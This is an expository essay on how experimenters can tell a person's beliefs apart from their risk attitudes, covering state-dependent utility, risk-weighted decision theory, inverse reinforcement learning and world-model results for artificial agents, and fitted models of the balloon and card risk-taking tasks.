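In letters that Jacques Drèze published in 1987, Aumann objected to Savage's premise that the value of an outcome doesn't depend on which state occurs, even though Aumann's own theorem with Anscombe relies on it. The standard example comes from those letters. In Tsakas's version, a rare neurological disease has paralysed a man, and his wife is willing to pay at most $10,000 for insurance that pays $100,000 if he doesn't recover. If money is worth the same to her either way, she must think he has a 90% chance of recovery. But she would make the same choice if she thought he had a 10% chance and valued money 81 times as much if he recovered, because they could enjoy it together. Savage replied that "the problem is serious, but I am willing to live with it" until something better came along.

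Drèze had proposed in 1961 to solve this by letting the person influence what happens. Suppose Peter and Dora will each get $10 whether or not the balloon bursts, and an experimenter offers to sell them a sturdier balloon. Peter won't pay anything for it, but Dora will, because her $10 is worth four times as much to her if the balloon survives. Emma will also pay, to avoid the bang, but she won't pay more if the $10 becomes $20. This approach only works for events that haven't happened yet.

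In 1983, Edi Karni and colleagues suggested asking people what they would choose if the states had specified probabilities. Those choices have to be hypothetical when the state is a husband's illness, but an experimenter can actually set the odds that a balloon bursts. Suppose Dora learns that another balloon has a 20% chance of bursting, and she will pay only about 6 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it does. This implies that a dollar is worth a quarter as much to her if the balloon bursts as it is if the balloon doesn't. Her price of 20 cents for the original ticket then implies that she believes the original balloon has a 50% chance of bursting. The inference assumes that she believes the stated odds and that either burst would upset her equally. A mechanism Karni proposed in 1999 approaches the true belief only as the payments grow without limit, so using it with balloons would be expensive.

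A cheaper test comes from Tsakas (2021), in *Identification of misreported beliefs*. The experimenter first asks for a probability and rewards accuracy with a better chance of winning a fixed prize. Dora reports an 80% chance of survival. The experimenter then offers her two coin flips:

- Heads brings both a $1 prize and a sturdier balloon, and tails brings neither.
- Heads brings only the prize, and tails brings only the sturdier balloon.

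Suppose the sturdier balloon would raise Dora's probability of survival from 50% to 60%. The prize's value to her would then rise from 1 to 0.6 × 1.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 1.12, so she prefers the flip that offers both the prize and the sturdier balloon or neither. Peter doesn't care which flip he gets. Tsakas proves that a preference for "both or neither" means the reported probability of survival is too high, a preference for "one or the other" means it is too low, and indifference means it is accurate.

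This takes only one extra question, and the experimenter doesn't need to know how much the sturdier balloon helps. But the player has to agree that it helps, maximise expected utility, and care about it only because it is less likely to burst. The answer shows the direction of the error but not its size.

### Asking about something else

Tsakas's later method recovers the belief itself by asking about a *proxy*, a related fact that the person has no independent reason to care about. Suppose the paralysed man enters a drug trial in which he has a 50% chance of getting the drug and otherwise gets a placebo. His wife doesn't know which he got. To learn how likely she thinks he is to recover, the experimenter asks her how likely it is that he got the drug if he recovers, and how likely if he doesn't. She says 80% and 40%.

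The experimenter pays for her answer about recovery only if the patient recovers, and for her other answer only if he doesn't. Money may be worth far more to her in one case than in the other, but within each case it is worth the same whether he had the drug or the placebo. So she has no reason to distort either answer.

If x is her probability that he recovers, her answers have to average out to the 50% chance of getting the drug:

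0.8x + 0.4(1 − x) = 0.5.

This gives x = 0.25, so her probability that he recovers is 0.25. A fifth of that, 0.05, is her probability that he gets the placebo and recovers. Since he has a 0.5 probability of getting the placebo, her probability that he recovers if he gets it is 0.05/0.5 = 0.1. This is also her probability that he would recover without the trial, because a placebo changes nothing.

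An experimenter could do the same with Dora by flipping a coin to choose between an ordinary balloon and a reinforced one. Suppose she thinks the ordinary balloon has a 50% chance of bursting within 26 pumps and the reinforced one has a 25% chance. If asked how likely it is that the balloon was reinforced, she will say one third if it burst and 60% if it survived. The experimenter can work out the 50% from these two answers and the coin's odds, but could not learn it from any of her bets on the ordinary balloon.

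The method has four conditions. Once Dora knows whether the balloon burst, the value of money to her mustn't depend on whether it was ordinary or reinforced. The coin flip mustn't change her belief about the ordinary balloon. She must believe that the coin is fair. And she must think that reinforcement changes the chance of a burst, since otherwise her two answers would be equal and any x would solve the equation. Tsakas acknowledges that choices can test only the last condition, and only if the first is true. But these assumptions are easier to accept than the one they replace. It is much more plausible that a wife doesn't care which pill her husband took, given how he is, than that she doesn't care how he is. Tsakas compares the method to instrumental variables in statistics, where a researcher also replaces an implausible assumption with one about a carefully chosen third variable.

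If there is no convenient trial, the experimenter can usually construct a proxy. For example, the wife might hear a forecast of her husband's recovery and learn the chance that it came from a charlatan. The experimenter then asks her about who made the forecast. Unlike Drèze's approach, this method also works for facts that are already settled.

In practice, people have to reason backwards from effects to causes, and small mistakes can change the result a lot. If Dora said 65% instead of 60% for a balloon that survives, the calculation would put her probability of a burst at 63% instead of 50%.

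### When the player weights probabilities

Wanda squares every probability of winning, so she will pay only 25 cents for a coin flip that returns $1 if it lands heads. Someone using Ramsey's method would wrongly conclude that she gives heads a 25% chance.

The philosopher Lara Buchak defends a theory of players like Wanda in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). As Neth explains it, a *risk-weighted* player has a belief p, a utility function u and a risk function r, which converts each probability into a decision weight. A bet that pays b if E happens and a worse prize w if it doesn't is worth

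u(w) + r(p(E)) × [u(b) − u(w)].

With more prizes, the player starts with the utility of the worst one. For each better prize, she adds the gain in utility over the prize ranked just below it, multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of getting at least the better prize. Wanda's r(p) is p². If r(p) = p, the formula is ordinary expected utility.

The main evidence for such theories is a puzzle Maurice Allais published in 1953. Many people prefer a sure $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people often prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Nobody who maximizes expected utility can have both preferences, whatever their utility function. If the utility of nothing is zero, the first preference requires 11% of the utility of $1 million to exceed 10% of the utility of $5 million,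 and the second requires the opposite. A player with Wanda's risk function and a square-root utility would make both choices. In units where $1 million has a utility of 1, the sure $1 million is worth 1 and the gamble 0.992, while the 10% chance of $5 million is worth 0.022 and the 11% chance of $1 million 0.012.

Buchak proved that a rich enough set of preferences uniquely determines a risk-weighted player's belief and risk function, but the proof doesn't give a way to find them. Neth supplies a procedure, based on Ramsey's way of finding an even-odds event. If Wanda doesn't care whether a prize is on heads or on tails, the two must have equal weight for her. Since her risk function r always increases with probability, equal weights mean equal probabilities. Likewise, if she doesn't care which of 100 lottery tickets carries the prize, each ticket must have a probability of 1% for her, and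 any 80 of them a probability of 80%.

The experimenter can then ask each player to compare a bet on the balloon with the lottery. The balloon bet pays $1 if the balloon survives 26 pumps. Wanda thinks this bet is as good as 80 lottery tickets for the same prize, so she believes the balloon has an 80% chance of surviving. She will pay 64 cents for either, so r(0.8) is 0.64. Cara will also pay 64 cents for the balloon bet, but she thinks it is as good as 64 tickets, so her belief is 64%. A single comparison with a lottery is enough to tell Wanda and Cara apart, even though they make the same choices throughout the ordinary game.

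Neth's procedure for measuring the risk function requires the experimenter to know the player's utility function already, and each bet must have a sure prize that exactly matches it. It also needs lotteries that the player regards as fair, with enough tickets for the desired precision. Neth calls this a mild idealisation, and it surely is for the two decimal places a balloon experiment needs. But he follows Savage in assuming that prizes are worth the same in every state, so the procedure could not distinguish Dora from Peter, because both would match a burst to 20 tickets.

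### Inferring an artificial agent's goals or beliefs

All these methods assume that the player follows some rule, such as maximising expected utility. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can learn without assuming a rule. They studied inverse reinforcement learning, in which a computer infers from someone's behaviour the *reward function* that the person is trying to maximise. This function gives each action in each situation a numerical score. People make systematic mistakes, so the observer also has to infer the *planner*, which turns the reward function into behaviour. False beliefs about a balloon would be part of the planner.

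"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" proves that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner (the rule that turns goals into actions). An agent that always stops inflating a balloon at 43 pumps might be trying to make money while expecting early bursts. It might also have no goals and follow a fixed habit, or want nothing except to stop at 43. It might even want to avoid stopping at 43 but always choose the worst possible action by its own standards. Watching the agent for longer doesn't help, because the proof already assumes that the observer has perfect knowledge of its behaviour and surroundings.

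Preferring simpler explanations does not rule out the implausible ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour. The explanation that an agent wants to do exactly what it does adds almost nothing to that minimum, while a sensible explanation of a person, including her particular biases, adds a lot. Flipping the sign of both the reward function and the planner also barely changes the length, so an agent that tries to make money is about as simple as one that tries to lose money but acts against that goal.

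The claim about flipped signs is proved, given a reasonable programming language. The claim that sensible explanations are longer rests on an informal argument, and the authors label it a conjecture. They conclude that observers need "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and that observation can't supply these. Expected utility with a prize worth the same in every state is a strong assumption of this kind.

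Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, take the goals as known and recover the probabilities instead. Suppose an agent can have a machine pump as many balloons as it likes, 26 times each. The experimenter gives it a goal it can reach in either of two ways. It can press button A and then have at most k of the next 100 balloons burst, or press button B and then have more than k burst. The first button it presses shows which outcome it treats as more likely. A competent agent presses B when k is small and A when k is large. If it switches at around k = 20, the probability of a burst must be about 20%.

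Dora's problem doesn't arise here, because the experimenter defines success and it counts equally by either route. The general result covers any environment with finitely many states, all of which the agent can see and can reach from one another, and whose odds stay fixed. The agent must succeed at every goal of up to n successive steps at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. Its choices then determine each transition probability P to within

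√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For a probability of 0.2 and goals of 101 steps, the bound is 0.057 for a perfect agent and 0.08 for one that succeeds half as often as it could. Richens and colleagues also trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The average error in the recovered probabilities was still low, and it shrank as the agents learned to reach longer goals.

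Richens and colleagues proved that if an agent only pursues goals that it must achieve on the next step, its choices may place no limits at all on the transition probabilities. Their main theorem also assumes that the agent never randomises, but a language model that samples its answers does. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise, provided they succeed more than half as often as the best possible agent. The error in the estimated transition probabilities still shrinks as the goals get longer.

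The theorem is awkward for telling Ann from Cara because it assumes that the agent does well in the real world, so the probabilities it recovers are the real ones. An agent with Cara's pessimism would make bad choices and might not meet this condition. Richens and colleagues offer a variant in which the agent only has to do well according to its own model of the world, and the same procedure then recovers that model, including its mistakes. This variant assumes that the agent has such a model and pursues only the goal it is given. An agent that disliked bursts for reasons unrelated to that goal might press A too often, and its dislike would wrongly appear as optimism in the recovered model.

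### Is there an actual belief to find?

Peter and Dora make the same bets, so one might ask what it means to say that Dora "really" believes the chance is 50%. On the classical view, only preferences can be observed, and a belief is by definition the probability in the best representation of them. Dora's belief would then be 20%, because only the representation with that probability values a dollar the same in every state. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, describes an early opinion among theorists that there was no real problem, since all the equivalent representations predict the same choices between bets.

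Tsakas thinks that actual beliefs exist, and his main argument is that people use each other's beliefs for more than predicting each other's choices. An investor deciding what to buy wants to know what a property expert thinks will happen to house prices, not whether the expert is going to buy a house. Similarly, anyone deciding whether to bring a nervous dog into the room would want to know Dora's actual belief, which is 50%, and the 20 cents she pays for a ticket would mislead them.

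The representations also predict different choices in some cases. If both players learn that the true chance is 20%, Peter will still pay 20 cents for the burst ticket, while Dora will pay only 6. A defender of the classical view can accept this by requiring a representation to fit choices made after new information as well. Tsakas says his own theorem can be read this way, with "belief" as a label for the unique probability it yields. The two sides could then run the same experiment and report the same number, but they would still disagree about the conditions that no choice can test, such as the condition that Dora doesn't care which balloon it was. Tsakas takes these conditions to be true or false of Dora, while the classical view treats them as part of what "belief" means.

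The classical view seems least convincing when the player is very simple. Richens and colleagues point out that one can often assign beliefs and utilities even to an agent that acts at random, although acting at random doesn't require a model of the world. Their theorem shows that an agent's choices encode a model of its environment, but it doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan, and they make no claim about what the agent knows.

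A one-line program that always stops at 43 pumps fits Ann's description as long as the game stays the same. If the experimenter announced that burst points now ran up to 256, Ann would move to 85 pumps, but the program would still stop at 43.

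## How well do models of human balloon play separate the two?

A typical session of the balloon game has thirty balloons, and players tend to change their stopping points as they go. Psychologists have built models that try to use these changes to separate belief from risk preference. Seeing balloons burst or survive should change a player's belief about the odds but not her attitude to risk, so her reaction to each balloon might show which of the two is making her stop.

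### A belief, a target and some noise

The best-known models come from *Modeling behavior in a clinically diagnostic sequential risk-taking task* (Wallsten, Pleskac and Lejuez, 2005). Pleskac's doctoral dissertation, *Evaluating Cognitive Sequential Risk-Taking Models* (2004), sets out the equations.

In the version they preferred, the player believes that every pump has the same chance, p, of bursting the balloon. (In the real task, the chance rises with each pump.) The model represents her starting belief as a count of imaginary past pumps and bursts. If she starts as though she had seen 4 bursts in 174 pumps, she estimates p at 2.3%. After each balloon, she adds its pumps and any burst to the count and updates her estimate of p.

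Before each balloon, she chooses a target. She thinks she will survive k pumps with probability (1 − p)^k, and her utility for money is the amount raised to a power γ. So she maximises (1 − p)^k × k^γ, and calculus gives

target = −γ / ln(1 − p).

A γ of 1 means she values every dollar equally, and a γ of 0.5 gives her Ann's square-root utility. With a γ of 1 and the belief above, her first target is 43 pumps. If she collects at 43, her count becomes 4 bursts in 217 pumps and her next target is 54. If the balloon bursts on the 20th pump instead, her count becomes 5 in 194 and her target drops to 38.

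Finally, the model adds noise. The probability that she makes the i-th pump, if she gets that far, is

1 / (1 + e^(β(i − target))).

The parameter β measures how closely she sticks to the plan. With a β of 0.2 and a target of 43, she makes the 33rd pump 88% of the time, the 43rd half the time and the 53rd 12% of the time. But she can stop at any pump, and these chances add up, so even if the balloon never bursts, she has about a 50% chance of stopping before the 33rd. With a β of 1, she would typically make 42 pumps. A player with a lower β therefore looks a lot like a player with a lower target.

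Wallsten and colleagues fitted this model and three others to the choices of 58 people. The four models differ in whether the player thinks the chance of a burst is constant or rising, and in whether she plans ahead or weighs up each pump as it comes. The two models with a constant chance fitted better than the two with a rising one, which suggests that the players had misunderstood the task.

The planned-target version was chosen because its parameters γ and β correlated with the players' self-reported risky behaviour, while none of the rival constant-chance model's parameters did. Since this correlation was used to choose the model, it is weaker evidence for the model than it would otherwise be.

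### How learning could tell two players apart

For a single balloon, the target depends only on the ratio of γ to −ln(1 − p). A γ of 1 with a 5% chance of a burst gives a target of about 19.5, and so does a γ of 0.5 with a 2.53% chance. A target of 43 requires a 2.3% chance if γ is 1 and a 1.2% chance if γ is 0.5. This trade-off between belief and utility is why Ann and Cara stop at the same point.

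Suppose that one player has a γ of 1 and starts with 4 imaginary bursts in 174 pumps, while another has a γ of 0.5 and starts with 2 in 173. Both aim for 43 pumps. If both collect on the first balloon, they aim for 54 on the next, and their targets keep matching until a balloon bursts. But a burst on the 20th pump of the first balloon would lower the first player's target to 38 and the second's to 32. The gap grows over a session. A player who always stops at 43 can expect about 10 bursts in 1,080 pumps over thirty balloons. After adding that record to their counts, the first player would aim for 89 and the second for 52.

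So learning separates belief from utility if people learn in the way the model assumes. This assumption matters for a player who keeps stopping at 43 pumps all session, because her behavior has two possible explanations. She may have learned the actual burst rate she sees, about 0.9% per pump, and have a γ of about 0.4. Or she may be risk-neutral and so sure of her initial belief in a 2.3% rate that thirty balloons hardly change it. The model allows both because it can give her initial belief the weight of hundreds or millions of imaginary pumps.

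The assumption that the chance of a burst is constant can also make a risk-neutral player look risk-averse. Suppose she knows the true odds and always stops at 64 pumps, the best possible plan. About 1.04% of her pumps will burst the balloon. If she thought this chance was constant, she would aim for 96 pumps, so the model fits her stop at 64 with a γ of 0.67, which implies risk aversion.

The rising-chance version avoids this error. A player who thinks the balloon can take at most n pumps has a target of nγ/(γ + 1). With n set to 128, a stop at 64 gives a γ of 1 and a stop at 43 gives 0.5. Both values are correct if the player knows the odds. But Ben, who has a γ of 1 and thinks n is 86, would also stop at 43, so a researcher who set n to 128 would get a γ of 0.5 for him, the same as for Ann.

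### What happened when players could see the odds

Pleskac tested the models with a fishing game that works like the balloon task. Each pond held one blue fish and many red ones. Each cast caught a fish at random. A red fish added 5 cents to the pot, and the blue fish wiped it out. In some ponds, which started with 128 fish, the player kept each catch, so the risk rose with each cast, as with the balloon. In others, which had 65 fish, each catch went back and the risk stayed constant. These numbers put the best plan at about 64 casts in both kinds of pond. On sunny days the screen showed how many fish were in the pond, and on cloudy days it didn't.

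Seventy-one people each played all four versions, making thirty trips to each pond. The averages below exclude trips that ended with the blue fish. The last column shows the correlation between a player's average and the number of drug types the player reported having tried.

| Caught fish | Number of fish | Average casts | Correlation with drug use |
|---|---|---|---|
| kept | shown | 39.0 | 0.38 |
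| kept | hidden | 31.6 | 0.15 |
| put back | shown | 32.2 | 0.32 |
| put back | hidden | 28.1 | 0.09 |

People cast more when they could see the odds, so part of their caution probably came from pessimism or from a dislike of unknown odds. But they still stopped far short of 64 casts. Showing the number of fish closed less than a quarter of the gap to 64 when players kept the fish, and about a ninth when they put them back. Risk aversion may explain some of the remaining gap, but so may tedium or bad arithmetic, since a player who knows that one fish in 128 is blue may not know her chance of surviving 40 casts. The correlations with drug use were also higher when players could see the odds, as one would expect if differences in their guesses about the odds had been hiding a real difference in their attitudes to risk.

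The game also showed that the models can reveal something about belief. On cloudy days, players knew whether the fish went back but not how many there were. Of the two planned-target models, the one with the correct rule fitted better for about two thirds of the players in each kind of pond. The models that evaluate each cast separately did worse, with the constant-risk version fitting better even when players kept the fish.

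The beliefs were harder to estimate. In the cloudy ponds where caught fish went back in the water, the fit gave a quarter of the players starting beliefs as strong as if they came from at least 1,495 imaginary casts. Thirty trips of 28 casts come to 840, so nothing these players saw could have changed their beliefs very much. The average was nearly seven million imaginary casts, which suggests that for some players the data barely limited how high the estimate could go.

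In those ponds, the number of casts was almost uncorrelated with an index of how heavily people had used drugs (0.11). Yet in the fitted model, which used one γ for both kinds of cloudy pond, heavier users tended to have a higher γ (a correlation of 0.24) and less initial confidence that a cast was safe (−0.37). It would be strange if heavy drug users were unusually pessimistic. A high γ and a pessimistic belief cancel out in the target, so the fitting may have split one weak correlation into two opposite ones.

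Probability weighting made estimation harder still, because Pleskac couldn't estimate γ and the strength of the weighting separately within one kind of pond. He therefore required both to be the same whether or not the fish went back. Even then, the results depended on the upper limit he set for γ. With a limit of 3, a model without weighting was best for 52 players and his preferred weighting model for 2. With a limit of 1, which rules out a utility function that favours risk, the numbers were 31 and 30. He chose the lower limit because it agrees with other research on how people value money. That is reasonable, but it means the evidence for weighting came partly from outside the game.

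Pleskac also found that standard methods for choosing between models often chose the wrong one. When he simulated players who weighed up each cast in the sunny ponds, a method that penalises extra parameters chose the planned-target model for 80 of 100 players when fish were kept and 94 of 100 when they were put back. Without the penalty, the comparison favoured the cast-by-cast model, even when the simulated players had planned ahead. He had some independent evidence for planning, because 39 of his 71 human players picked it from a list as the description of what they had done.

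### Parameters that come back, and what they mean

Researchers can test a model as Helzner did, by simulating players with known parameters and checking whether fitting the model recovers them. De Groot reports that the learning parameters of Wallsten's best model failed this test. The failure isn't surprising, because a belief that changes little with experience can easily produce the same play as a low γ.

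Van Ravenzwaaij, Dutilh and Wagenmakers (2011), in *Cognitive model decomposition of the BART*, examined a simpler version with only γ and β. They recovered both parameters accurately in simulations with realistic numbers of players and balloons. They then applied a hierarchical version to people who had played after drinking different amounts of alcohol. In this version, each person's parameters come from a distribution shared by the group.

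The simpler model works because it no longer estimates belief. *A Joint Modelling Approach to Analyze Risky Decisions* (D'Alessandro, Gallitto and colleagues, 2020) points out that the model assumes the player knows the chance of a burst from the start and never changes her mind. Suppose the true chance is 10% per pump. A risk-neutral player who thinks it is 19% will aim for 4.7 pumps, and the model, using 10%, will give her a γ of 0.5. A recovery study can't catch this mistake, because all its simulated players have the belief that the model assumes. If alcohol makes a burst seem less likely, that change too can only appear as a difference in γ or β, because the model holds belief fixed.

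Kennedy, Simpson and Gelman's *The experiment is just as important as the likelihood* raises a different doubt about the two-parameter model. It uses data from one player, George, who pumped while sober, tipsy and drunk, with burst chances of 10%, 15% and 20%. A Bayesian has to choose plausible ranges for γ and β before looking at a player's choices, and the paper checks what the usual wide ranges would predict. At first, the predictions ran as high as 200 pumps, although George never got past 10. The simulation had left out the bursts, which aren't needed in the formula for fitting the model but are needed to simulate the experiment. With bursts included, the predictions were sensible.

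Bursts also limit what we can learn from the data. With a 10% chance of bursting per pump, a γ of 5 gives a target of 47 pumps and a γ of 10 gives a target of 95, but fewer than 1% of balloons survive 47 pumps, so players with these two values would be almost impossible to tell apart. Kennedy and colleagues also question whether so few choices, over such a narrow range of pumps, can distinguish a small change in γ from a small change in β. George's data favoured a model in which his parameters varied between conditions, and the evidence for it disappeared when they shuffled the conditions, but that comparison doesn't show which parameter changed.

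D'Alessandro and colleagues restored a changing belief to the model. They modelled 24 people playing 36 balloons each, and estimated each player's belief from the trend in how often her pumps had succeeded so far. This is better than assuming that she knew the odds all along. However, it makes her belief depend on her record, so a pessimist and an optimist with the same record are assigned much the same belief, and any difference between them is attributed to γ.

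Researchers don't agree on what to call γ. De Groot calls it risk-taking, while *Risky decision-making is associated with residential choice in healthy older adults* treats it as a measure of "reward sensitivity". In practice, γ captures any part of a player's target that the model's estimate of her belief can't explain. That part could come from her risk attitude, an unusual belief or boredom with clicking.

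### Adding loss aversion

The most prominent recent alternative is the exponential-weight mean-variance model, introduced in *Development of a novel computational model for the Balloon Analogue Risk Task* (Park, Yang and colleagues, 2021). Two of its five parameters describe belief. One is the player's starting estimate of the chance of a burst, and the other is a learning rate that controls how fast she replaces this estimate with the burst rate she has seen. According to *Mathematical Modeling of Risk-Taking in Bipolar Disorder*, the starting estimate has a weight of e^(−ξn) after n pumps, where ξ is the learning rate, and the observed rate has the rest. If ξ is 0.001, the starting estimate still has 37% of the weight after 1,000 pumps.

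The other three parameters turn the belief into a choice. If the pot holds m pumps' worth of money, the next pump adds one unit with probability 1 − p and loses m units with probability p. The model values it at

U = (1 − p) − pλm + ρp(1 − p)(1 + λm)².

Here λ is loss aversion. When λ is above 1, a lost unit counts for more than a gained one. The last term is the variance of the gamble times ρ, the player's taste for risk, which is negative if she dislikes risk. She pumps with probability 1/(1 + e^(−τU)), where τ measures how consistent her choices are.

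Park and colleagues report that this model fits balloon choices better than earlier ones and that simulations recover its parameters more reliably. But differences in belief and value can still offset each other within any one balloon. If ρ is zero, a player with a λ of 1 who thinks the chance of a burst is 1 in 44 is indifferent about pumping once the pot holds 43 units. So is a player with a λ of 2 who thinks the chance is 1 in 87. With a 1% difference in τ, the two players have identical choice probabilities for every pump.

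Allowing a taste for risk doesn't solve this. The exponent, τU, becomes a quadratic function of m with three coefficients, but the model has four unknowns (p, λ, ρ and τ), so a range of beliefs will fit any one balloon equally well. As in Wallsten's models, only the learning rule can narrow the range. Because the modelled player again treats the chance of a burst as constant, someone who knows the true odds and correctly stops at 64 would look loss-averse, with a λ of about 1.5 if ρ is zero.

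Conflicting results for heroin users give a practical reason for concern. In *The Exponential Weight Updating Model*, Park, Yang and colleagues (2019) fitted an earlier version of the model to healthy people and to people with past opiate or stimulant dependence. They found that heroin users had an *increased* preference for risk and less loss aversion than the other groups. The 2021 paper describes its data in the same terms but reports that heroin-dependent people had a *reduced* preference for risk. If both papers used the same players, the pumps were the same and only the formula that turned them into preferences had changed. Both papers reported that their model fitted better and recovered its parameters better than its rivals.

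Other comparisons don't settle which model to use. The bipolar study favoured the mean-variance model over three others. In *Catastrophizing and Risk-Taking*, a four-parameter model beat the mean-variance model by a Bayes factor of 2.05, so the data were only about twice as likely under the four-parameter model. Zhou, Myung and Pitt's *The Scaled Target Learning Model* describes learning as an adjustment of the pumping strategy after wins and losses, and its model did at least as well as three competitors. If players only move a target up after a win and down after a burst, they may not be using any probability, which would make it hard to infer their beliefs from a fitted model.

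### How caution can protect a wrong belief

All these models rely on a player's experience to identify her beliefs. But a player who collects after 43 pumps never finds out where the balloon would have burst, so her caution limits what she can learn.

How much this matters depends on what the player gets wrong. Ben thinks burst points run only up to 86, so he expects half his balloons to burst before he collects at 43. Over thirty balloons, he expects 15 bursts and will see about 10. That result favours the true range of 1 to 128 over his theory by only about 5.5 to 1, so if he began by thinking his theory ten times as likely, he would still prefer it at the end of the session. If the screen showed him each balloon's burst point after he collected, about one balloon in three would have a burst point above 86, and a single one would prove him wrong.

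Finn knows the correct odds for the first 43 pumps, but he is convinced that any balloon that survives them will burst on the 44th. He always collects at 43, so he never sees evidence against this belief and could play for a year without learning that he is wrong. A researcher who assumed that this experience had taught him the true odds would call him risk-averse.

*Mislearning from Censored Data* (He, 2018) studies a related problem in which stopping early makes people more pessimistic over time. In the main example, successive managers interview candidates one at a time and stop when they find someone good enough. Each manager learns about the applicant pool from the experience of earlier managers. They all commit the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of bad luck makes good luck more likely.

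Since managers stop after a good candidate, they only see later candidates when the early ones were poor. If the next candidate is good, they think this was due to happen and learn little from it. If the next is poor too, they are surprised and conclude that the whole pool is bad. Their pessimism makes the next managers settle for less. These managers then keep searching only after even worse candidates, expect an even stronger recovery, and become more pessimistic when it doesn't come. He proves that beliefs and behaviour settle at a point where people are too pessimistic and stop too soon. The same happens to one person who plays repeatedly and thinks only about the current round.

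In this model, people without the gambler's fallacy learn the truth even though they stop early, and people with it learn the truth if they can see afterwards what they would have drawn. Unlike Finn, people with the fallacy don't have a fixed wrong idea about something they never observe. Subsidizing longer searches also reduces their pessimism, because they see more draws. The theorem doesn't apply directly to balloons, where the player stops to protect a growing pot and not because she has drawn something good. But it suggests that showing every burst point should make players less pessimistic, which may partly explain the high averages in the two studies De Groot cites.

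Wichary, Pachur and colleagues (2017), in *Response*, describe an experiment in which the researchers controlled when the first three balloons burst. Players whose early balloons burst quickly were more cautious for the rest of the game than those whose early balloons lasted. Because the experimenters created this difference, it can't have come from risk attitudes that people brought with them. The obvious explanation is that the early bursts changed what players believed about the balloons, and the unlucky players' caution would then have given them fewer chances to correct that belief. But three quick bursts might also make the next loss feel worse, and the number of pumps alone can't rule that out.

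### Asking players or telling them the odds

None of the models above uses players' stated beliefs. When Fricke and colleagues asked players to match the balloon colours to the maximum burst points, most couldn't, even after 60 balloons. A player who kept a running count for each colour, as players in Wallsten's model do, should have found this fairly easy. Perhaps people learn something that helps them pump but that they can't report. Or they may learn far less than the models assume, in which case researchers who use the models will mistake unchanged beliefs for stable preferences.

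A researcher can instead tell players the odds. In the Columbia Card Task, which Figner and colleagues introduced in 2009, the player sees 32 cards face down. The screen shows how many of them are loss cards, how many points each safe card earns and how many points a loss card deducts. She turns over as many cards as she likes, and the round ends when she stops or hits a loss card. A loss card deducts a fixed amount, whereas a burst balloon loses the whole pot. In one version she turns the cards one by one, and in another she says in advance how many she wants to turn.

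The researcher varies the gain per safe card, the size of the loss and the number of loss cards separately from round to round. With 30 points per safe card, a 250-point loss and one loss card, turning 23 cards gives the best average score. The best number of cards to turn falls to 4 if there are three loss cards, and to 6 if there is still one loss card but the loss is 750 points. A player's choices across such rounds show how strongly she responds to gains, losses and probabilities. De Groot considers this a major advantage over the balloon task because measuring these responses doesn't require a fitted model.

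Stated odds help only if players believe them, and researchers often rig tasks of this kind. In most rounds they place the loss at the last possible choice, so that players can stop where they want, and they add some rounds with early losses to keep the game credible. De Groot warns that the resulting failure rates in the card task often differ from those of an unrigged game. If players hit too few loss cards, they may come to trust their experience over the stated odds. A player who then turns more cards may seem fonder of risk when she has only noticed that the cards are safer than stated.

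## Which experimental designs can tell the two apart?

If Ann, Ben and Cara only choose when to stop, they all stop at the same pump. But an experimenter can also tell them the odds, offer them other bets on the balloon, or pay them to say how likely it is to burst. With each of these methods, the experimenter can still mistake an attitude to risk for a belief if the method's assumptions about how players behave are wrong.

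### Telling players the odds

Suppose people play the usual game with hidden odds. The experimenter then announces that every burst point from 1 to 128 is equally likely, and they play again. Ann already knew that, so she still stops at 43. Ben and Cara want the highest average payoff, so they move to 64.

If the experimenter assumes that a player's utility is some power of money, they can calculate that power from the second stop. It is about 0.5 for Ann and exactly 1 for Ben and Cara. But the experimenter can't use the replay to tell Ben from Cara, since they stop at the same place both times. The replay also doesn't show why Ann stays at 43, because Wanda, who squares probabilities, and Emma, who hates the bang, would stay there too.

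This design works only if players believe the odds they are shown, as in the card task and Pleskac's sunny ponds. If Cara thinks there is a 50% chance that the announcement is false and her old belief is right, her best stopping point is 54 pumps. The experimenter would estimate a power of 0.73 and call her mildly risk-averse, although she doesn't mind risk at all. Letting players draw the burst point from a bag of 128 numbered chips would make the odds easier to trust. A table of survival chances would help players who can't work out, for example, how likely the balloon is to survive 43 pumps.

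Practice or boredom may also change when players stop. To measure this, the experimenter can have a second group replay the game without any announcement. The announcement replaces whatever players believed before, so the experimenter has to ask about their original beliefs first.

### Matching the balloon to a stated chance

A machine will pump a balloon 43 times. Ann chooses between a bet that pays $10 if the balloon survives and a ticket with a stated chance of winning the same $10. She takes the bet when the ticket's chance is 40% and the ticket when its chance is 80%. She switches at 66%, which is her matching probability. Ben switches at 50% and Cara at 44%.

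Utility and probability weighting don't affect these answers. Write p for the player's belief that the balloon will survive, m for the stated chance on the ticket, and w for the function that turns probabilities into decision weights. The two options are worth

- balloon: u(0) + w(p) × [u(10) − u(0)]
- ticket: u(0) + w(m) × [u(10) − u(0)].

The prizes are the same, so the utility terms are equal and the better option is the one with the larger weight. Because w always increases with probability, that is also the option with the larger probability. The player is therefore indifferent only when m equals p, so Wanda switches at 66%, like Ann.

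Asking about other numbers of pumps reveals more of each player's belief. Ben's and Cara's switch points are only 6 percentage points apart at 43 pumps, but at 85 pumps Cara switches at 11% and Ben at 1%, while Ann switches at 34%. An experimenter can therefore tell the two pessimists apart more easily by asking about higher numbers of pumps.

An experimenter who knows a player's beliefs can learn something about her attitude to risk from her original stop. Ann's answers would show that she stopped at 43 without expecting an early burst, so something other than pessimism must have made her stop. Her answers don't show whether the cause was the curvature of her utility function or something else, such as probability weighting.

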